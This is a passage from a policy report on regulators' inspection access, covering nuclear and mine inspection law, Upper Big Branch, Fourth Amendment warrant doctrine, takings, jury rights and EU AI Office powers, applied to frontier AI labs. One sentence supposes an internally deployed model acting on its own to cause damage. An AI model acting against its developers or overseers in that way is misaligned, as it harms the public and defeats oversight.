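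The NRC issued a subpoena for the computer's contents. The owner replied in August that he had thrown the computer away because it was broken. In September, a former assistant told the agency that the owner had hidden it in an attic and destroyed it after receiving the subpoena. The assistant also said the owner had asked him to falsify the missing records. The inspectors probably could not have learned this from the company's files.

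On 11 March 2004 the NRC suspended the licence with immediate effect and explained its reasons in *EA-03-177* (2004). The company had to stop its licensed radiography and lock up its radioactive material. It had 20 days to answer or request a hearing. In the meantime, it could ask for the suspension to be lifted if the order rested on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

The company later asked for a hearing, then withdrew the request when the NRC agreed to a meeting. There, the owner said an employee had thrown the computer parts from a truck in the owner's presence. The NRC held the owner responsible regardless of who threw them. In January 2005 it ordered the company to transfer all its radioactive material within 20 days, after which the licence would be revoked.

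The NRC found that the company had committed nine deliberate violations, most of them involving unsafe work rather than obstruction. For example, it took radiographs without a second qualified person present. Still, the agency's reasoning in its order, published in the Federal Register as *KTL Roudebush Testing, Kansas City, MO; Order Revoking License* (2005), depended heavily on trust. The NRC concluded that it could not rely on the owner's integrity and would never have issued the licence had it known about his conduct. The NRC cannot watch every job site, so it depends on companies to keep honest records.

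None of the three companies ran a power plant. A plant's owner would find the NRC's letters harder to ignore, because the agency's inspectors have an office on site and the owner has far more to lose than a firm with a few gauges.

### Access since the 2025 executive order

Because the access rules are mostly regulations, the NRC can change them without a vote in Congress. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the agency to make a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Nine months later, CustomsMobile's copy of 50.70 still had the wording that gives inspectors access equivalent to that of plant employees. Part 53, a new reactor licensing framework that the NRC issued after the order, also requires applicants and licence holders to ensure that inspectors have "unfettered access" to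 their sites (CustomsMobile, *§ 53.1600*).

The NRC amended Part 50 again in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, so the February wording may not be the current rule. On 1 July the agency also proposed a 553-page package that would amend eight parts of its regulations, including Part 50 and Part 2, which contains the procedure for orders. The main topics that POWER describes, such as the legal definition of construction and emergency preparedness, do not include inspectors' access. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists changes from a second proposal, made in September, and these do not include inspectors' access either. However, one of them would reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping, and the right to see records is less useful if companies keep fewer of them.

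The larger change so far is in how much the agency uses its access. Nilsen reported in March 2026 on an internal NRC document proposing to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent, although officials said the cuts would not affect resident inspectors. The Nuclear Energy Institute, in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, has praised a revised approach that reduces direct inspection. The institute represents the industry and has an interest in presenting this as progress, but like Nilsen, it describes a move towards less inspection. Inspectors with less time will find fewer faults, even if their access is unfettered.

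### A licence that can be withdrawn

This system depends on a licence that the regulator can take away. Inspectors rarely have to force their way in, because a reactor owner who kept them out would risk losing the licence the plant needs to earn income. The threat also has to be believable, but a reactor may supply much of a region's electricity, and closing one over a dispute about access could be as awkward for the government as barring a medicine that patients need.

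Withdrawing a licence does not remove the hazard either. The suspended radiography company still had to guard its iridium, and the NRC delayed the revocation until the material had been transferred to someone else. US law does not yet require a licence to train a frontier AI model or to use it inside the company, so an official whom a developer turned away would have no licence to suspend.

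## How does US mine law guarantee entry without a warrant or notice?

Federal mine inspectors get their right of access from the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (Mine Act), which requires the government to inspect every mine several times a year and bans giving the owner advance notice. The inspectors work for the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor. They cannot enforce access by suspending a licence or barring sales.

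### What section 103 requires

Section 103(a), the first part of the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*, gives inspectors "a right of entry to, upon, or through any coal or other mine". It omits the drug law's requirements that an FDA officer come at a reasonable time and hand over a written notice. A mine inspector may arrive in the middle of the night shift and needs only an authorization from the Secretary of Labor.

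MSHA must inspect each underground mine "in its entirety" at least four times a year and each surface mine at least twice. According to *Inspections and Investigations*, coal mines and other mines came under separate laws before 1977. Underground coal mines already had four inspections a year, but other underground mines were guaranteed only one.

Gassy mines get more inspections. If a mine gives off more than a million cubic feet of methane or other explosive gas in 24 hours, or a gas explosion has killed or seriously injured someone there in the past five years, an inspector must make a spot inspection at least once every five working days. Mines that release less gas have spot inspections every ten or fifteen working days. The visits must come at irregular intervals, so that a mine manager can't predict the day even when an inspection is due that week.

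Section 103(a) also says that "no advance notice of an inspection shall be provided to any person", with an exception for health researchers. MSHA's *Program Policy Manual* adds a few narrow exceptions. An inspector who wants to see the late shift may arrange a meeting time so that representatives can join him, but the meeting place should not reveal which area he will inspect. But the Act also requires MSHA to tell the operator at once when a miner reports an imminent danger, which almost always reveals that an inspector is coming.

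A representative chosen by the miners and one from the company may accompany the inspector. A miners' representative who works at the mine loses no pay for this time. If the miners have no representative, the inspector must consult a reasonable number of them. Miners know about problems that an outsider might take days to find, such as a conveyor that jams or a part of the roof that worries the crew. They can also trigger an inspection by giving MSHA a signed notice of a violation or danger. The operator receives a copy without their names.

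### What happens when an operator refuses

Under MSHA's manual, if a mine operator turns an inspector away, the inspector asks why, explains that the Act requires the inspection, and warns that a citation and a penalty will follow. MSHA's *Citation and Order Writing Handbook* (2025) also requires him to call his supervisor, who tries to settle the matter with the operator.

If that fails, the inspector issues a citation, a written finding that the operator has violated section 103(a). The citation sets a deadline for letting the inspector in, and the manual suggests 30 minutes. The inspector closes the citation if the operator relents and otherwise issues an order under section 104(b). This is normally a "withdrawal order", which forces the company to take its workers out of the affected part of the mine until it fixes the fault. For a refusal, however, the inspector writes "no area affected"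 on the form, and the mine can keep producing coal. An operator who still refuses is then defying the order as well as the Act.

The inspector does not force his way in, and MSHA policy is that he leaves if a confrontation seems about to turn violent. The government's lawyers can then sue in a federal district court under section 108. The grounds include refusing to admit an inspector, refusing to permit an inspection, delaying or hindering an inspector, and withholding records (U.S. Code, 2024). The statute doesn't require a citation before the suit, although MSHA's procedure is to issue one first. A judge can then order the operator to let the inspector in.

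MSHA's manual treats many kinds of obstruction as refusal, including pulling the workers out when an inspector arrives, cutting the power or ventilation, and refusing to provide transport in a mine that the inspector can't cover on foot. An operator who objects to one particular inspector is refusing the whole agency. Demanding a warrant is also a refusal, since the Supreme Court upheld warrantless mine inspections in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). For indirect refusals, the manual requires clear evidence of intent, a stricter standard for inspectors than the FDA's guidance sets. A locked gate is not enough by itself, because the mine may be closed for the day, but it is a refusal if production continues behind it and nobody answers the inspector.

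### What refusal costs

Section 110 sets fines for mine operators that rise with inflation (U.S. Code, *Penalties*). The current maximum is $90,649 for a violation, plus up to $9,820 for each day that the operator fails to correct it (MSHA, *Existing and Inflation-Adjusted Penalties*). These are still the 2025 amounts because the Department of Labor (2026) cancelled this year's increase, owing to the same gap in inflation data that kept the NRC's fines from rising.

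A larger maximum of $332,376 applies to "flagrant" violations, but MSHA reserves that category for breaches of health and safety standards, and refusing entry breaks the Act itself. Under MSHA's handbook, inspectors also record a refusal as having no likelihood of causing injury and affecting zero people. Because fines depend partly on the seriousness of the violation, this could make a refusal look trivial, although the eCFR's *Determination of penalty amount; special assessment* lets MSHA set aside the usual calculation.

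Actual fines can be very small. C&B Mining refused a spot inspection connected with possible abandoned workings, and the administrative law judge, Barbour (1993), found the violation very serious and highly negligent. He still cut the proposed penalty from $1,000 to $500 after finding that the company was small and had hardly any history of violations.

Even the maximum fines would not deter a large company. The imaginary company from the first section makes a profit of $1 million a day. If it kept a mine inspector out for ten days, it would face at most about $189,000 in fines, less than 2 percent of its profit over the same period. The fines are a weaker penalty than a sales bar or the suspension of a reactor's licence.

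Operators also face pressure from the courts and the criminal law. A mine operator who knowingly disobeys a section 104 order faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, and a second conviction can bring five years. Directors and managers who knowingly authorized the disobedience face the same penalties. MSHA says refusals are rare and frequently end in litigation. An operator who refuses can expect to gain a delay, probably a short one.

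Under the manual, if an operator refuses entry during an inspection period, MSHA no longer counts an inspection as required for that period. Inspectors can still return, but the guarantee of four visits a year is weakest for mines that refuse entry.

### Advance notice at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. MSHA's investigators concluded in December 2011 that a methane ignition had set off coal dust that the company had allowed to build up. They also found that the company had routinely warned its crews about inspections and had recorded hazards in its internal books but not in the official ones.

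The company could hide violations without refusing inspectors entry. When inspectors reached the gate, guards announced them over the radio, and office staff passed the news to the crews underground. Inspectors at a large mine need time to get from the gate to where miners are cutting coal, and in that time a foreman could improve the airflow, spread crushed limestone over the coal dust or stop the machines.

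Hughie Stover, the head of security, was the first person convicted. He had told investigators that the mine had no practice of giving advance notice, although he had trained guards to give it. He had also ordered the disposal of thousands of pages of security records. A jury found him guilty in October 2011 of making false statements and obstructing the investigation, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

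Gary May, a mine superintendent, pleaded guilty in 2012 to conspiring to obstruct MSHA and received 21 months in prison. He admitted giving advance notice of inspections and redirecting air to the area an inspector was about to visit. He had also ordered an electrician to disable the methane monitor on a cutting machine two months before the explosion. David Hughart, who had run other Massey operations, pleaded guilty in 2013 to a similar conspiracy and received 42 months. He said in court that Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, had been behind the warnings, which Blankenship denied through his lawyer. In December 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of the felony charges. He was sent to prison for a year.

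The Mine Act makes it a crime to give advance notice of an inspection, but the maximum penalty is six months in prison and a $1,000 fine, which Congress has not raised since 1977. Falsifying a record that the Act requires can bring up to five years in prison. Prosecutors got longer sentences at Massey by charging people with lying, destroying evidence and conspiracy under general criminal law. If Stover had told the truth and kept his files, he would have been much harder to punish severely.

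Advance notice is more useful to a company than refusal. In the formula from the first section, a warning reduces p, the chance that inspectors find a violation. A company that can hide a problem in half an hour can admit every inspector, so the penalty for refusal never applies, however large it is. The NRC's ban on announcing inspectors guards against the same tactic.

The warnings were only part of why frequent inspections at Upper Big Branch were of limited use. Inspectors had repeatedly ordered miners out of parts of the mine, but MSHA's internal review in 2012 found that its staff had missed shortcomings in how the company controlled coal dust.

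### How far the right reaches into records

Mine operators must report injuries and illnesses to MSHA, but those that want a good safety record have a reason to leave some out. In 2010 MSHA decided that its inspectors should be able to check these reports. According to Justia's *Bickett v. Fed. Mine Safety & Review Comm'n* (2013), it told 39 operators they would have to let inspectors review employees' medical and personnel records. Two of them, Big Ridge and Peabody Midwest Mining, refused.

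MSHA issued citations, then orders for failing to comply, and imposed daily penalties. The companies contested them before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that decides disputes under the Act. An administrative law judge upheld the citations in modified form. According to a summary of FMSHRC's *Big Ridge, Inc. v. Secretary of Labor* (2011), MSHA could obtain narrowly limited records that were relevant and necessary for checking the injury reports. The Commission affirmed the result in a decision by Jordan, Young and colleagues. The companies appealed to the Seventh Circuit, and some of their miners joined the case to defend the privacy of their own medical files.

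Hamilton (2013), writing for the court in *Big Ridge, Incorporated v. Federal Mine Safety and Review*, rejected all of the companies' and miners' challenges to MSHA's demands for documents. The legal basis for the demands was section 103(h), which requires operators to provide the information that the Secretary "may reasonably require", and a regulation under it, 30 CFR 50.41. The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit denies petitions seeking review of mine safety regulations* reports that the companies had claimed the demands were searches without a warrant and the daily penalties denied them due process, while the miners had claimed a Fourth Amendment right to privacy in their records. The court called the privacy concerns important, as the Wisconsin Law Journal (2013) reported, but concluded that Congress had given MSHA "powerful tools to protect miners", including these demands.

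The decision lets an inspector check a company's injury reports against its other records. If a mine reports three injuries in a quarter, he can compare that number with sick notes and payroll entries. Without those records, he could confirm only that the company had filled in the form. But MSHA already had a specific reporting rule to enforce and asked for files that would show whether companies were following it. The ruling doesn't establish that an inspector may read any personnel file without such a purpose.

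### What a schedule and surprise add

A regulator that may inspect only on suspicion runs into the circular problem that Kwon and Casper described for AI developers. A fixed schedule avoids it, because the inspector doesn't need a tip or have to convince anyone that the company has done something wrong. A scheduled visit also involves no accusation, so an owner who gets four inspections a year, like all his competitors, has less reason to dispute why he was chosen.

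If a hazard lasts for 30 days in one part of an underground mine, and an inspector visits that part on one randomly chosen day each quarter, he has about a one in three chance of being there while it exists. At a mine on the five-day schedule, an inspector would come at least three times in those 30 days, though he might look elsewhere. If MSHA waited for a complaint, detection would depend entirely on whether a miner noticed the hazard and was willing to report it.

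These odds hold only if the company doesn't know the day of the inspection. If it does, it can suspend the dangerous practice and resume it afterwards, so the government may learn less from four announced inspections than from one unannounced visit. Inspectors also need to keep the advantage of surprise after they pass the front gate, as Upper Big Branch showed. That would be hard at an AI developer, where a message can reach every employee before the inspector has signed in and staff can change a system's settings in seconds. Automatic logs that employees can't alter might be more useful there than unannounced visits.

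Mine law also provides for inspections based on suspicion. Miners can call in an inspector, and a fatal explosion puts a mine on the five-day list. The regular schedule sets a minimum number of inspections that MSHA must carry out and mines must accept. MSHA could not stop inspecting underground mines four times a year unless the statute changed, whereas the NRC could plan its cuts in inspection hours without asking Congress.

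## Could US inspectors enter an AI lab without a warrant?

Mine inspectors can enter without a warrant because the Supreme Court counts mining among a few exceptions to the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. No federal statute yet gives inspectors a right to enter an AI lab and examine its models. If Congress passed one modeled on the Mine Act, a developer would probably argue that inspectors still needed a warrant. That argument would be strong today, but Congress could weaken it by regulating the industry more closely.

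### The warrant rule for businesses

In 1963 a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine visit learned that Roland Camara was living on the ground floor of a building whose permit did not allow it. Camara repeatedly refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city charged him with a crime. The Supreme Court ruled in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that he could insist on a warrant.

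The Court also made that warrant easy to obtain. In a criminal investigation, police must show probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. A housing inspector doesn't have to suspect anything and must show only that the city has reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect, such as their age or the time since the last inspection, and that this building meets them. The FDA seeks this kind of warrant, called an administrative warrant, when a firm refuses entry.

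*See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, extended the rule to businesses. Norman See was convicted for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a citywide round of checks. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, but said it was not questioning licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale.

The Supreme Court soon allowed exceptions to the warrant requirement. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents suspected a New York caterer of refilling liquor bottles and broke the lock on its storeroom when its president refused to open it. The Court accepted that Congress could authorise warrantless inspections of the liquor trade, because the government had long supervised it closely. It still ruled against the agents, because Congress had set a fine for refusing entry and had not authorised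 them to force their way in.

*United States v. Biswell* (1972) concerned a pawnbroker with a federal licence to sell sporting guns. An agent searched his locked storeroom without a warrant and found two sawed-off rifles. The Court upheld the search, reasoning that a dealer who enters a heavily regulated business and accepts a licence knows that officials will inspect his records and his guns.

The government then tried to extend this reasoning to almost every employer in the country. In September 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, came to Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. He had no warrant and was not responding to a complaint, so the firm's president refused to let him into the working areas. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the firm.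 It declined to treat nearly all of American commerce as closely regulated just because minimum-wage and working-hours rules applied to it.

The ruling restricted OSHA less than it might seem. The Court expected most businesses to consent, and an inspector who was turned away could get a warrant and return without warning. According to *Workplace Inspections*, a training text from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, OSHA can currently obtain a warrant either with evidence of a violation or under the lower administrative standard that *Camara* introduced.

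### Mines, junkyards and hotels

In July 1978 a federal inspector visited quarries belonging to the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company to see whether it had corrected 25 violations from an earlier inspection. After about an hour the company's president, Douglas Dewey, refused to let him continue without a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Mine Act's warrantless inspections, citing the dangers of mining and the Act's limits on inspectors. They followed a set schedule and checked for compliance with known standards. If a company refused them entry, they had to ask a judge for an order, and the company could raise its objections there.

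The junkyard case gave the exception its present form. At about noon on 17 November 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's yard in Brooklyn, where he took cars apart and sold the pieces. They asked for his licence and the record book that New York law required, and he had neither. They copied down vehicle identification numbers, checked them against a police computer and arrested him for possessing stolen vehicles and parts. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business:

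1. The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulation.
2. The regulation must need warrantless inspections in order to work.
3. The statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must make owners aware that officials will inspect them periodically for specific purposes, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

New York met the first condition by citing more than 130,000 cars reported stolen in the state in 1976, with losses above $225 million. It met the second because stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly, so inspectors had to arrive without notice.

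A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the requirement to show the records on demand. The majority held that, outside closely regulated industries, a business must have the chance of precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker considers its objection before it faces a penalty for refusing. The review is needed only if the business objects, and it can be conducted by an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within an agency.

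Under drug law, a manufacturer risks a bar on its sales as soon as it obstructs an inspector. If a court found that AI was not closely regulated, *Patel* would prevent Congress from applying the same rule to AI developers without first offering them a hearing on whether the inspector's demand was lawful. The bar could take effect after a decision against the developer.

### Is frontier AI a closely regulated industry?

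According to *Patel*, the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. The majority declined to add hotels partly because nothing inherent in running one posed a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Rory Little, a law professor, thought the opinion appeared to restrict the older doctrine (*An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*).

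A developer opposing warrantless entry would begin by pointing out how little regulation there is. It needs no licence to train a model, and no official inspects it on a schedule. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a formally voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models before release, although HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) argues that the framework is backed by the threat of export controls. Illinois's SB 315 relies on disclosure and annual third-party audits, and the law firm Akerman called the bill "intentionally modest". Rules that apply to all companies would not help the government, since the *Patel* majority gave no weight to the taxes, business licences and sanitary standards that hotels share with many other trades.

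An inspection clause alone would probably not change this. The majority thought Los Angeles was wise not to argue that its own ordinance made hotels closely regulated. If a power to inspect were enough to bring an industry within the exception, every inspection law could be used to justify its own warrantless searches.

Regulatory history also favours the developer. In *Burger*, vehicle dismantling was a fairly new business, but the Court treated it as a branch of the junk trade, which New York had regulated for at least 140 years. Frontier AI's closest predecessor is the software industry, which has never had a comparable system of licences and inspections.

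The government would reply that the regulation need not be old. In *Dewey*, in a passage quoted in *Burger*, the Court said it would be absurd if new industries such as nuclear power could never face warrantless inspection just because their regulation was recent. The facts of *Burger* support this. New York passed its licensing law for vehicle dismantlers in 1973 and added the inspection provision in 1979, three years before police inspected Burger's junkyard. Congress could likewise require frontier developers to hold licences, keep specified records and meet safety standards, and provide for regular inspections to check compliance. A company that had worked under such rules for some years would have little reason to be surprised by an inspection.

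A developer and the government would disagree most about danger. The *Patel* majority accepted that criminals use hotels, but said that they also use practically all other commercial premises, and distinguished these from "intrinsically dangerous" businesses. A developer could compare its model to a hotel, since most customers use it harmlessly and a few abuse it. The government could answer that a lab is more like a mine, because the hazard exists before there are any customers. A model without safeguards, running inside the company with access to its servers, might do damage on its own or help an employee do it.

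The government's answer seems to me the better one for the most capable models, but judges would want evidence for it. 

Mining had a long record of deaths and New York had theft figures, but much of the concern about AI involves harm that has not happened yet. Illinois legislators wrote SB 315 around catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and Akerman thought it difficult to argue that such risks should go unregulated. *Dewey* also gives the government some support, because its remark about nuclear power referred to "enormous potential safety and health problems" and did not depend on past accidents.

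Lower courts have often given inspectors more leeway than *Patel* would suggest. The H2O Open Casebook, a free law textbook, lists the Sixth, Eighth and Ninth Circuits as having extended *Biswell*'s reasoning to inspections under the food and drug law. A New York appellate court has let the city's sheriff resume warrantless inspections of hemp shops, a young trade (Bloomberg Government's *NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains in its *Thompson v. Wilson* brief of the "vast number" of industries now treated as closely regulated.

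Other judges have been more careful about allowing warrantless inspections. Kansas requires some animal businesses to make their premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. In June 2024 the Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, revived a challenge to warrantless inspections under that law and told the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the judges emphasised that the industry had no long tradition of regulation. A dispute about the breadth of the exception for closely regulated businesses is before the Second Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026) argues that the trial judge read the exception too broadly.

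Under current law, a court would very probably find that frontier AI is not a closely regulated industry. That could change after several years of licensing and regular inspection, and the evidence of danger would then matter most.

### Burger's three conditions at a lab

Even a closely regulated developer could challenge an inspection law that failed one of the conditions in *Burger*. The government would have little trouble meeting the first, a substantial interest, because preventing mass casualties or the theft of a dangerous model is at least as important as preventing car theft.

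The government would find it harder to show that warrantless inspections are necessary. Los Angeles argued that hoteliers would falsify their registers if they had time to object, and the Court answered that police could get a warrant without telling the hotel, or guard the register until a hearing. A developer would argue that inspectors could do the same for its logs. The government could reply that an officer cannot guard a system running across thousands of machines as easily as a hotel register. It could also argue that a warrant is better suited to a single visit than to an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with continuing access.

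A recent case about lobster boats offers some support for continuous monitoring. Maine requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry a device that reports their vessel's position whenever it is in the water. The First Circuit applied *Burger* and ruled for the state in November 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026, according to AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*, but that does not mean it endorsed the ruling. The Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) also notes that the lobstermen conceded that their industry was closely regulated, which is the point an AI developer would contest most strongly.

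Whether a law meets the third condition depends on how it is drafted. The Court approved of the Mine Act's minimum of four visits a year and faulted Los Angeles for leaving police free to choose which hotels to search and when. A law for AI could set a number of visits and neutral grounds for extra ones. A rule giving inspectors the same access as employees, as nuclear inspectors have, might be easier to challenge, since its scope would change with the company's own practices and a court could find it too loosely defined.

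Inspectors would also have to keep to the purpose of the inspection. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), the Seventh Circuit ruled that state troopers had improperly used a routine truck inspection to investigate a drug tip (Wallentine, *Administrative Inspections Are Not a Shortcut Around the Fourth Amendment*). But *Burger* allows an inspector who comes across evidence of another crime to act on it. An inspector at an AI lab could therefore probably report a fraud she came across, but the FBI could not send her in to look for one.

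A developer might not have to wait for an inspector before suing. *Patel* confirmed that a business can challenge an inspection law as written, though it must show that every search the law authorises would be unconstitutional. Complaints about how inspectors might behave are harder to bring before a search happens. The Ninth Circuit (2026) held in August that two home-based gun dealers could not challenge searches that were still hypothetical.

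### Warrants, consent and subpoenas

Congress could avoid most of this dispute by requiring a warrant. A judge can issue one *ex parte*, after hearing only the government, so the company learns of it when the inspector arrives. Under *Camara*, a neutral inspection plan would be enough to justify the warrant. The agency might plan quarterly inspections of every developer that trains models above a certain size, draw the dates by lot, and show the judge that this company's turn had come. The delay would probably be short, as it usually was for the FDA.

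An administrative warrant still has to serve an administrative purpose. In May 2025 a federal judge in Texas refused to issue one for an immigration raid on a workplace, holding that the government needed a criminal warrant (Inside Privacy, "U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of…"). Congress should expressly authorise AI inspection warrants and define what they cover, so that judges do not have to guess.

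A second route is consent, which Congress can require as a condition of a licence. *See* did not restrict licensing inspections, and nuclear operators accept entry in order to run a reactor. But there are limits to what the government can demand in return for a licence. In the Kansas case, the Tenth Circuit also revived the claim that the state could not make a licence conditional on giving up Fourth Amendment rights. A frontier AI licence would be legally safer if the inspections it required were reasonable, with a defined scope and a way to seek review by a judge.

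Consent can also come through a contract. A federal agency that buys a model can ask for inspection rights as a term of the sale. A developer that later refused an inspection could lose the contract, but the agency might still need to go to court to enter. These terms would not cover developers without federal contracts.

An agency can seek information without entering a lab by using an administrative subpoena, a written demand, usually for documents or testimony, that the agency issues itself. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission wanted reports from salt producers to check that they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that such a demand is valid if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite, and seeks reasonably relevant information. The agency does not need to suspect a violation and can investigate just to make sure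 there isn't one.

A company that objects to an administrative subpoena can refuse and make its case in court before it faces punishment, so the process includes precompliance review. These subpoenas are also common, and a 2002 Justice Department report cited in *Patel* found about 335 federal powers to issue them. They are probably the least contentious way to obtain a developer's test results, incident reports and internal messages. But they do not let an official walk around the building or watch a model run, and how much the records reveal depends on what the company wrote down.

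### Trade secrets in the government's hands

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and trade secrets can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose safety data the company had submitted to register pesticides, or use the data in considering a rival's application. The Supreme Court decided the claim for each set of data according to what protection the law gave when Monsanto submitted it.

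Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Monsanto relied on that guarantee, so disclosing or using the data later could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency might use or release any data it submitted, and by submitting data anyway it accepted those terms in return for the right to sell its pesticides. The Court also held that Monsanto could not block the programme if it could sue the government for compensation afterwards.

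An inspector who examines model weights on the developer's own machines and copies nothing would therefore be unlikely to commit a taking of property. The legal risk would arise if the government published what it learned or passed it to competitors. If a statute promised secrecy and officials broke that promise, the developer would have a claim for compensation. The government could reasonably accept that liability in exchange for cooperation, but compensation would not restore the secrecy of weights that had reached the public or a foreign government.

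*Monsanto* fits internal deployment less well. The company had to disclose information to get permission to sell. A developer that uses a model only inside the company seeks no such permission, so the government would have to offer another benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a special benefit, and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. Whether AI is inherently dangerous would therefore matter here as well.

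Physical access raises a similar question about takings. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by requiring farms to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It said that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, especially where the government makes access a reasonable condition of a permit or licence. That reasoning would cover a government inspector at a licensed lab, but it might not cover a private evaluator stationed at an unlicensed one, in which case Congress might have to pay the company for the intrusion.

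### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of civil suits that English common-law courts once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own judges. The decision prompted challenges to similar arrangements at other agencies, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026).

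The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued penalties of more than $100 million against AT&T and Verizon after outside companies gained access to their customers' location data, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026). The Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's penalty because there had been no jury, while the Second Circuit accepted the FCC's process. On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed with the Second Circuit by eight votes to one. It held that issuing the penalties did not violate the right to a jury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

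The reason was that the FCC's orders did not themselves oblige anyone to pay. If a carrier refuses, the government must sue, and the carrier then gets a fresh jury trial. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) reads the ruling as resting entirely on that limited effect. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, also points to the explicit statutory right to a jury before anyone could enforce the penalties.

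An AI regulator could safely use the FCC's model, but it would have to wait for a trial before it collected any money. It might also be able to impose fines for refusal without a jury. In *Atlas Roofing Co. v. OSHRC* (1977), the Court allowed this for workplace safety violations because Congress had created duties that did not exist at common law. A duty to admit an inspector is closer to those duties than to the fraud at issue in *Jarkesy*. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished *Atlas Roofing* without overruling it, but read it narrowly, so relying on it would be risky.

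A sales bar or licence suspension is less open to legal challenge because neither is a demand for money, although the company would still be entitled to a fair hearing. Large daily fines have a further weakness, because the Court held in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that a state could not threaten penalties so severe that companies dared not challenge a law's validity in court. The Mine Act survived a similar complaint in *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994) because its penalties became payable only after a court had the chance to review them. A daily fine on an AI developer could therefore keep growing while the company argued its case, provided that it did not have to pay until the case was over.

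## What can the EU AI Office demand, and what does refusal cost?

The European Union already has part of the access law that the United States lacks. Its 2024 AI Act regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises their providers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information from providers, examine their models, require changes and impose fines.

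Under the scope clause in law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is established, so it covers OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission cannot send officers into a building in San Francisco, so it relies, as the FDA does with foreign drug plants, on the company's wish to keep selling.

Article 53 requires providers to document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, called "models with systemic risk", to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission uses its powers mainly to check whether providers are meeting these duties.

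### Requests for information

The AI Office starts informally, through technical compliance dialogues with providers. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

The first formal step is a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents it must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. Like a US agency issuing an administrative subpoena, the Commission does not have to suspect a violation. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also prompt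 a request if it needs information for its own work.

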